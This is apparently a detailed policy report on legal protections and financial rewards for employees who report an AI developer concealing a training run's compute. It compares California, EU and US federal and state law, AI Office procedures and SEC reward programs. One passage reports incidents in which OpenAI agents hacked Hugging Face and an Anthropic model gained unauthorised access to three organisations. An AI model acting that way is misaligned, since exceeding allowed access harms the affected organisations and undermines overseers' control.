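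The attorney general must begin publishing annual reports in 2027, which will provide the first official information about whistleblowers. They will contain only anonymised, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed. They would not have to include a network engineer's report under section 1102.5. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests, so a lack of news about whistleblowers would be poor evidence that nobody had come forward.

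Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal in the House. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would override state laws and create new federal duties for AI companies. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expected the state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thought the new Congress might adopt a federal standard.

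A federal law that overrode only SB 53 would remove the California duties that a split run might breach, but employees would keep their general right to report violations under section 1102.5. If Congress replaced those duties with federal ones, section 1102.5 would protect employees who reported breaches of the new duties, because it already covers federal law. A federal duty to declare training compute would give the network engineer more protection than SB 53 does now.

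## What does EU law protect?

EU law protects more kinds of people than California law does, and makes it easier for them to win in court. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports about breaches of the EU AI Act, including a missing or false notice to the European Commission. But it works through the national laws of the member states, so an engineer in a company's Paris or Dublin office could rely on it, while probably no European law would stop the company from retaliating against a colleague in California who sent the same report.

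### Who has protection

The main law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which requires EU governments to pass national laws that meet minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Those laws may give more protection than the directive requires, and employees normally rely on them in court.

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, managers, non-executive directors, trainees, volunteers and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The breach can be at any organisation a person deals with through work, so a technician who replaces chips at a European site for an outside firm could report the AI developer as well as their own employer.

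The directive also protects people who help someone report, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for it at work. An engineer could therefore ask a colleague to check a compute estimate without leaving that colleague unprotected. Koivula and Koch note, in a guide to the directive written for people who work in AI, that only individuals count as helpers, not organisations that support whistleblowers.

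The directive protects only reports of breaches, but it does not limit protection to staff who manage safety incidents, as SB 53 does for reports of dangers that break no law. The directive also preserves the confidentiality of legal advice, so a company lawyer who knows why a run was split might still be unable to disclose the reason. A research lead who helped plan the split could be protected from retaliation for reporting it, but would not get immunity for taking part.

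### How much a person needs to know

To be protected, people need "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information is true when they report it and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. They keep their protection even if they turn out to be wrong. They may report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal a breach.

Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule can also be a breach, even if it doesn't technically break the rule. This could help an employee who learns that the company created four subsidiaries to keep each one's share of a run small. The employee could report the arrangement without first working out whether it was legal.

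The lower European threshold also helps. The four-site run would pass 10^25 operations in four and a half days, and any single site would pass it in 18 days. If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, the notice would fall due so early that the company would be in breach for most or all of the 90 days.

A network engineer who knows only the layout has nothing unlawful to report. Even with proof that the run had passed the threshold, the engineer would need reason to think the company had sent no notice or given a false figure.

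Reports about a model that never leaves the company are riskier for the employee. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use would qualify. An employee would be safer with evidence that the company planned to sell the model in Europe or was using it to provide services there.

### Managers, authorities and the press

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow up on it, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Governments must encourage people to report internally if the company can fix the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but employees may go straight to an authority. Going straight to an authority seems wiser for a split run, because the managers who would have to fix the problem may have planned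 it, and training could finish before any feedback was due.

Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which California's whistleblower sections do not. An employee who has reported to an authority may go public if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. An employee may go public at once if there are reasonable grounds to believe that:

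- the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest
- a report to an authority would risk retaliation
- an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone might destroy the evidence

A false compute figure would rarely look like an emergency. The risk of destroyed evidence is a better argument, since a company that hides a run might also delete its logs, but the engineer would need a specific reason to expect that. Koivula and Koch add that countries have implemented these rules differently, often making public disclosure a last resort. An employee who called a reporter, as many AI staff seem to have done, would be taking a serious risk in much of Europe too.

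### Retaliation, contracts and trade secrets

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, harassment and threats of any of these. It also covers blacklisting across an industry, which could matter a lot to a researcher in a field with few leading employers.

In court, employees must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had properly justified reasons. The directive sets no time limit on this presumption, while California's applies only to some employees and only for the first 90 days after a report.

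If an engineer in Paris reported a split run and lost their job six months later in a reorganisation, the company would have to justify the dismissal. It might succeed by showing that it never knew who made the report, so this rule is less useful to reporters who have stayed anonymous. They would also need to keep proof that they sent the report.

Employees must be able to get temporary court orders, where appropriate, and full compensation. Governments must penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct reports or bring abusive lawsuits against people who report. The European Union set no minimum for these penalties, so their size depends on the country. Governments must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

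No contract or company policy can remove these rights. A confidentiality agreement cannot forbid a protected report, and an arbitration clause signed in advance cannot limit the employee's rights. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration clauses, which was one of Luskin's criticisms of it.

Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle than under California's general law. Employees may disclose them if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. They are not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as breaking into a computer system. An engineer could probably hand over records of how many chips ran at each site, but copying the model's parameters would be much harder to justify.

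### How Article 87 connects the directive to AI

The directive lists the areas of law it covers, such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. AI was not on the list, but Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them.

The Commission said this protection would start on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some reports about AI were already protected because they concerned an area on the list. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the whole AI Act was already covered as a product safety law. That argument now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026.

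The EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the protection began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change Article 87, which has the same wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a version that marks every amendment, as in the original Act. The amendments also did not change the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

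An act published in Germany's federal law gazette on 28 July added breaches of the AI Act to the list of breaches covered by the German whistleblower law, and took effect the next day (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). This removes any doubt that someone in Berlin who reports a false notice is reporting a kind of breach the law covers.

Employees in other countries may be less certain of protection. Koivula and Koch warned that some governments might be late in adding the AI Act. They also noted that a 2024 Commission review found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including their protection against retaliation. An employee could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and takes effect without national legislation. The argument seems good, but few people would want to be the first to test it.

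### A report to the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a provider of these models may use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples, and AIWI adds suppliers.

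The person can write the report in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their name. The Office can ask follow-up questions through the tool's secure inbox, and the person can answer them while remaining anonymous. Follow-up questions matter for a split run because a first report may well leave out something the Office needs, such as how long the chips ran or whether all the sites were training the same model.

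Pingen gives the deadlines for the Office's replies. If someone reported the four-site run on its tenth day, those deadlines would fall roughly as follows.

| Step | Deadline | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | 7 working days | 20 |
| Say whether the Office can handle the case | 14 working days | 30 |
| Give feedback on what it is doing | 3 months | 100 |
| Give feedback in exceptional cases | 6 months | 190 |

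The Office could act sooner, but even if it met every deadline, it might not give its first substantial feedback until after the 90-day run had finished. An early report is therefore more likely to lead to a fine or restrictions on the finished model than to stop the training.

According to AIWI, three members of staff receive all the reports, and the Office needs the person's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI praises these commitments but says it can't verify them in practice. (It also advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge.)

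The directive lets national authorities reveal a whistleblower's identity if the law requires it for an investigation or court case, including to protect the rights of the accused. They must normally warn the whistleblower first. The Office has promised to meet the directive's standards, but someone who reports anonymously doesn't have to depend on that promise. Their report could still identify them if only a few people knew the details.

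The Commission also runs two channels that PPC Land, a marketing news site, compares with the whistleblower tool. One is for complaints about AI systems, and the other is for complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. Both require the complainant's name, and neither is meant for an engineer reporting a model developer.

Employees could instead report to a national authority. The directive gives them the same protection, on the same conditions, as people who report to EU bodies, although Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected reporting to a national authority to offer the strongest protection. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a national authority would have to pass the report on. Going straight to the Office therefore seems quicker and, on paper, just as safe.

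### What the Office can do with a report

The Office would probably start by talking to the company. WSGR Data Advisor reports that it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first step. If these don't settle the matter, the AI Act gives the Commission formal powers:

- **Documents and information.** The Commission can request the company's technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must give a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
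- **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- **Corrective measures.** The Commission can ask the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** The maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, comes to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

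The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy to show if it split a run to avoid a rule. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

A report would make the Office's request for information much more effective. The Office could ask for the number of parameters and tokens, separately ask for records of the chips at all four sites, and check whether both gave the same training compute. Without a report, it might not know that three of the sites were involved. The company would have to tell the truth or risk a fine for giving a false answer. More staff would probably also have to learn the secret to prepare a false answer.

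However, if the Office named all four sites in a request, the company would know that someone had talked. The Office could reduce this risk by asking several developers the same general questions about training compute.

The Office also has no obvious way to count the chips on site. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention visits to data centres. PPC Land reports that the July amendments added powers of inspection and sealing, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. But it connects these with AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. It is unclear whether the Office could use these powers to investigate a training run.

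### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) says the requests went to more than 30 recipients and covered the safety of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency.

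Asked in September about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on requests from the EU AI Office to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and another incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use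 models, but she did not mention training compute.

Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. A false compute figure would be a clearer case, because the Act requires the notice and the Commission has explained how to calculate the figure.

These accounts describe requests and warnings rather than fines, and trace the requests to public incidents and company documents rather than to whistleblowers. The European Commission's page about the tool does not give the number of reports received. There is therefore little evidence yet of how the Office treats a report from an employee, or how well it protects that employee.

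### An engineer in Paris, Dublin or California

Suppose an engineer finds that a US company told the Commission it used 5×10^25 operations to train a model, when it used 2×10^26. The company sells the model in Europe, so the AI Act applies to it even if all four training sites are in the United States.

If the engineer works in the Paris or Dublin office, the directive's protections apply through French or Irish law. The American parent may be responsible for the false notice, but the engineer can still report it because the directive covers organisations that a person deals with through work. Koivula and Koch say that people based in the EU are protected whatever their citizenship, even if their contract is under foreign law.

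Whistleblowers can also get help in their own country. In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority, and a coalition of 30 civil society groups support them. In Ireland, people can check with the Protected Disclosures Commissioner whether a disclosure would qualify before they make it. Ireland had not yet named a specialist body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote, but an engineer in Dublin can now use the AI Office's tool.

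If the engineer works in California under an American contract, the Office can accept and investigate the report in the same way, but AIWI concludes that the engineer would have no EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also say that EU law must govern the working relationship for the protection to apply, though their support is not fully independent because Koch founded AIWI. Someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract would be protected, but probably few engineers in San Francisco have such a contract.

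The directive leaves a little room to argue that it protects employees in California, since it does not explicitly exclude people who work abroad and it covers those who report to EU bodies. But it bans retaliation by requiring member states to prohibit it, and they have no authority to regulate employment in California. A local court or arbitrator would normally hear a dismissal case there, and would have little reason to apply French or Irish law.

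The Commission also probably could not fine the company for retaliating. Article 87 of the AI Act places no separate duty on developers. It refers to the directive, which leaves penalties for retaliation to the member states.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, does not cover reports of a false notice to Brussels. The engineer could therefore report clear proof of a breach of EU law to the right authority and still have no claim under either the directive or section 1102.5.

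State law could still protect the engineer if the same facts revealed a violation of US law and the engineer reported it to California's attorney general. AIWI suggests that US employees might also qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company misled its shareholders, though this requires a separate procedure. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on staying anonymous.

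A company could take advantage of this difference by assigning only American staff to a split run and keeping all four sites in the United States. Probably nobody who knew about the run would then have European protection, even if the company sold the model in Europe.

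## What protects contractors, cloud staff and employees elsewhere in the United States?

In most of the United States, people who report a split run depend on the law of the state where they work, which may protect them only if they can name a law the company has broken. No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. A Senate bill would protect AI workers nationwide, but it was still in committee in July 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

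Most people who work on frontier models are in California, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Most of the 50 or so people who know the layout are probably there too. But the chips can be anywhere. Microsoft's linked data centres, for instance, are in Wisconsin and Georgia. If the four sites in the example were outside California, their technicians would be too, including some who know the layout.

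Many of the hundreds of people who see part of the run work for a cloud company, a staffing firm or a power company, so the developer they might report isn't their employer. SB 53's protections don't cover contractors.

### Federal laws for particular industries

Congress has mostly protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Railway, aviation, food, nuclear and mining workers have their own statutes. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law. AI workers have no equivalent, as Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*.

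The closest substitutes are laws against financial fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a supervisor or the government about suspected securities, bank, mail or wire fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can also pay them a reward.

Sarbanes-Oxley now protects some workers whom a public company doesn't employ directly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) that AIWI published, reports that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

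A person using these laws would have to connect the false compute figure to money. An accountant might reasonably suspect fraud if a listed company told shareholders that it obeyed AI rules while hiding a run that could cost it 3% of its turnover in European fines. A technician who knows only that one site has 13,000 busy chips couldn't make that connection.

A federal criminal law covers anyone, including contractors, who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. An employer who retaliates can face up to 10 years in prison. But prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, so the person who reported can't use this law to get their job back.

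Where no statute applies, courts may still protect whistleblowers under a "public policy exception", which stops employers from dismissing people for some acts that benefit the public. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with such an exception, but they say courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation. According to LawAI, even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply the exception.

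### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add

Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in every state. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They would have to reasonably believe that they were reporting one of the following:

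- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or near the state of the art

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it would cover many dangers that SB 53 does not.

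The bill's weak point for cloud and contract staff is that it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work. Suppose a staffing firm employs a technician at one of the four sites. The firm could not dismiss the technician for a protected report. But the developer doesn't pay the technician, so the bill might not stop the developer from demanding that the firm send someone else. Gitau and colleagues raise the same problem for researchers at outside organisations that test models. More people may soon be in this position, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

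Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. This time limit matters because such complaints can take years. Wilson and colleagues report that the department's investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years.

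The employee would only have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. An employee who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could remove these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

The bill doesn't provide for fines on companies that retaliate, or for court orders to keep employees in their jobs while a case continues. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding both, along with protection for people on work visas. Many AI staff can stay in the United States only while their employer sponsors them, so losing a job could also force them to leave the country.

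### Would hiding a run's size count?

Hiding a run's size would not in itself break federal law, because Congress has set no compute threshold. As of 3 August 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In late September, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so breaking it would not violate federal law.

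An employee would therefore have to find some other federal violation. One possibility is a false statement to federal officials, which can be a crime even if the company had no duty to tell them anything. A developer might commit this crime by giving government testers a false compute figure. Another possibility is deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October as part of a consumer protection investigation, according to Lau and colleagues in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The commission might object if a company promised customers that it tested every large model and then hid one.

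Among legal violations, the bill covers only those of federal law, which excludes breaches of SB 53 or the EU AI Act. An engineer in Texas who correctly reported that a developer had broken SB 53 would have no claim under the bill unless the report also showed a danger or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to extend the bill to violations of state laws that relate to AI.

Reporting a danger would be easier than under SB 53, but the employee would still need evidence of what the model could do and might also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues call this last requirement unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and warn that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. A company that had never tested its hidden model would find that defence harder to use.

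The rule on security lapses may be the most useful part of the bill for the network engineer who knows only the layout. Training at four sites means sending updates to a valuable model over long distances. If the engineer found an unencrypted link, a report that someone could steal the model would probably qualify for protection. An official who read the report would also learn that the four sites were training one model. But this works only if the engineer has good reason to think the company's security is poor.

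### The bill's status in December 2026

The US Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on 15 May 2025. The following month, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Office of Sen. Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in committee, with no hearings or other activity.

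In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment can become law only if the final bill includes it.

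S. 1792 will expire if it has not passed by the time the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it would start again in committee. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The change of control need not hurt the bill, since three of its six original sponsors were Democrats.

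Congress could also protect AI whistleblowers through a broader law. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, has sections on retaliation, transparency and independent audits. Hashim and colleagues describe three more bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If any of these laws required developers to report their training compute, a false figure would violate federal law, and a reintroduced S. 1792 would protect anyone who reported the violation.

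### New York, Illinois and Texas

New York has one of the stronger state laws. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects private-sector employees who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Telling the employer about a split run could warn the people who planned it. The law makes exceptions, including when the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

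The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It adds duties for developers but has no whistleblower chapter like California's. Employees in New York could then rely on section 740 when reporting a breach of the RAISE Act, such as a missing safety document, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

Sayidali and colleagues say that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois has a rule similar to New York's. According to LawAI, it protects any employee who reports an employer's activity that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee at an Illinois data centre could rely on this if they reported a dangerous model that belonged to the data centre's owner. If the model belonged to a customer, the employee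 might have to argue that providing the chips was also a dangerous activity.

Texas has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Its courts protect employees dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime, which is different from reporting someone else's breach. Georgia courts do not recognise a general public policy exception to at-will employment. A company that can choose where to put its sites can also affect which of its technicians have protection, although land and power are far more likely to decide the location.

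### Contracts and shares that discourage reports

Even someone with legal protection may stay silent because of a contract. Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to share company information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought that using a government channel would have breached such an agreement. The employee may have been wrong about the law, but someone who believes that reporting would breach their contract is unlikely to report.

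The best-known dispute began in May 2024, when news reports revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms or lose shares they had already earned. The terms banned even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case AIWI also describes, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts.

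In July, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company also made staff get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop people from talking to regulators.

The dispute changed OpenAI's contracts more than it changed the law. In California, SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to use contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Elsewhere, LawAI says that companies can still use broad confidentiality agreements to prevent most kinds of whistleblowing. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees can't count on that. Arbitration clauses can be just as restrictive. Meta used one to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

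Employees can also lose money even if they sign nothing when they leave. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning they become the employee's in stages, and someone who loses their job normally loses any unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

S. 1792's remedies could leave out much of what an engineer would lose. On these figures, if an engineer lost a year's pay and a court counted only the cash part, double back pay would come to between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly a normal year's total pay. It would not replace several years of unvested shares, or any rise in their value. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to say that it does.

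### What these contracts cannot forbid

Two federal rules limit what companies can keep secret through contracts or lawsuits. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the commission about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even against a contract that never stopped anyone from reporting, which is useful because most people who stay silent leave no evidence of why. The OpenAI employees based their 2024 complaint on this rule. The rule protects only communication with the SEC.

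The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret "in confidence to a Federal, State, or local government official", or to a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate any suspected violation of law. It applies to contractors as well as employees. The two rules would probably apply to the split run as follows.

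| What the person does | Protected by Rule 21F-17? | Immune under the trade-secret law? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the SEC that the company misled investors about the run | Yes | Yes, if in confidence |
| Gives California's attorney general chip records that suggest a breach of SB 53 | No | Yes, if in confidence |
| Gives a state official trade secrets about a dangerous model, with no suspected violation | No | No |
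| Sends chip records to the EU's AI Office | No | Probably not, because its staff are not US officials |
| Gives chip records to a reporter | No | No |
| Takes a copy of the model's parameters home | No | No |

Immunity doesn't protect a person's job. An engineer who gave the attorney general the chip records could defeat a trade-secret lawsuit and still be fired, because California's general whistleblower law has an exception for trade secrets. Immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence.

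LawAI defends limits of this kind. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's employee to obtain the model's parameters and call it whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous model could also help someone misuse it. These are good reasons to exclude parameters and public disclosures, and the exclusions would do little to hinder reports of a split run, because chip records and the dates of the run are enough to estimate its training compute, and an official can receive them in private.

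Someone who wants to report a false notice to Brussels may be safest taking the records to a US lawyer first, since the immunity covers that. The lawyer could help them write a report to the AI Office that describes the breach without revealing trade secrets.

### Company whistleblowing policies

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its contracts, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticised the policy as too general about how the company would protect people. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, but Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same. Another AI company, which AIWI did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for such policies.

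Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees the law doesn't cover can still learn from a published policy where to report and what the company promises them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports, which would help employees judge whether reporting leads to anything. As of December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing this information.

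It is especially important who receives reports about a split run. OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a whistleblower sued. At a company with similar channels, an engineer who reported a false compute figure might be sending the report to the people who prepared the figure, or to their close colleagues.

A cloud technician would normally report to their own employer, which would have to decide whether to question a customer paying it $56 million for one site.

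## Could they be paid for reporting, and would that deter the company?

An employee could probably earn money from reporting a split run only if the company had also broken some other law, most likely by misleading its investors. The main American reward programs don't cover breaches of SB 53, and the EU pays nothing for reports about the AI Act. A new reward would do little in California, because the penalties are too small to worry a large developer, and a share of one wouldn't matter much to a senior engineer. European fines are large enough to worry a large developer, and a share of one would matter to a senior engineer.

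### How the SEC pays for information

The best-known reward program is the SEC's, which dates from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If someone volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay them between 10% and 30% of what it collects. That total includes any illegal profits the company has to give up. People who report together share one award.

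A person can send a tip under their own name, or anonymously through a lawyer. Anonymous tipsters have to tell the SEC who they are before it pays them, but their employer may never find out. When a case ends, the SEC publishes a notice, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to claim an award. The SEC pays awards from a fund of money collected from violators.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), important information and continued help to investigators raise the percentage, and using the company's internal channel can raise it too. Delay and involvement in the wrongdoing lower it. In the year to September 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A person normally gets the full 30% if the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and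 nothing counts against them.

These rules would favour engineers over the people who planned a split run. The SEC also restricts rewards for lawyers, senior officers and compliance staff who learn of a problem through their positions, which describes many of the nine people who know the purpose. An engineer who knows only the layout would usually face none of these limits. Working out the training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run could count as original analysis, but the engineer would still have to connect the result to a securities violation.

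Few tips lead to a payment. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It awarded a little over $60 million to 48 people that year, or about one award for every 300 tips if those two people's tips are excluded. This ratio is only a rough guide to anyone's chances, because most awards relate to tips from earlier years. In the following fiscal year, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

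The average award is also a poor guide to what a typical person gets. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that by August three people had received nearly 90% of that year's $88 million, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. In 2023, the average award was almost $9 million. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that large awards persuade senior executives to come forward. Kohn has an interest in the matter as a whistleblower lawyer, but his claim is plausible because executives have the most to lose.

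### Which other programs could pay?

Other American programs work in similar ways, but each covers a particular kind of violation, and none covers hiding a run's size.

| Program | Reward | What else the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 10–30% in cases over $1 million | Manipulate or deceive a derivatives market |
| Justice Department pilot | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, and less above that | Commit a listed crime, such as fraud in federal contracts |
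| Treasury program on money laundering and sanctions | 10–30% in cases over $1 million | Launder money or break US sanctions |
| Internal Revenue Service | 15–30% of the money collected, usually in disputes over $2 million | Underpay tax |
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of what the government recovers | Make a false claim for federal money |
| Proposed chip-export program | 10–30% of the fine collected | Break export controls |

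The CFTC is still paying whistleblowers large sums. It granted 15 awards totalling over $158 million in September (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported another 14 recipients in November. A split run would interest the CFTC only in unusual circumstances, for example if the company lied about its demand for power to profit from electricity futures.

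The Justice Department started its program in August 2024 as a three-year pilot, so it should continue until August 2027 unless the department ends it early. Payment is at the department's discretion. The Treasury has accepted tips about money laundering and sanctions for several years, but was slow to write rules for paying the people who send them. Neither program has an obvious use here. The tax program might help if the company split the run between subsidiaries, because they would have to charge each other for chips and for rights to the model, and false prices could move profits to a lower-tax country. An accountant could report that without knowing about compute thresholds.

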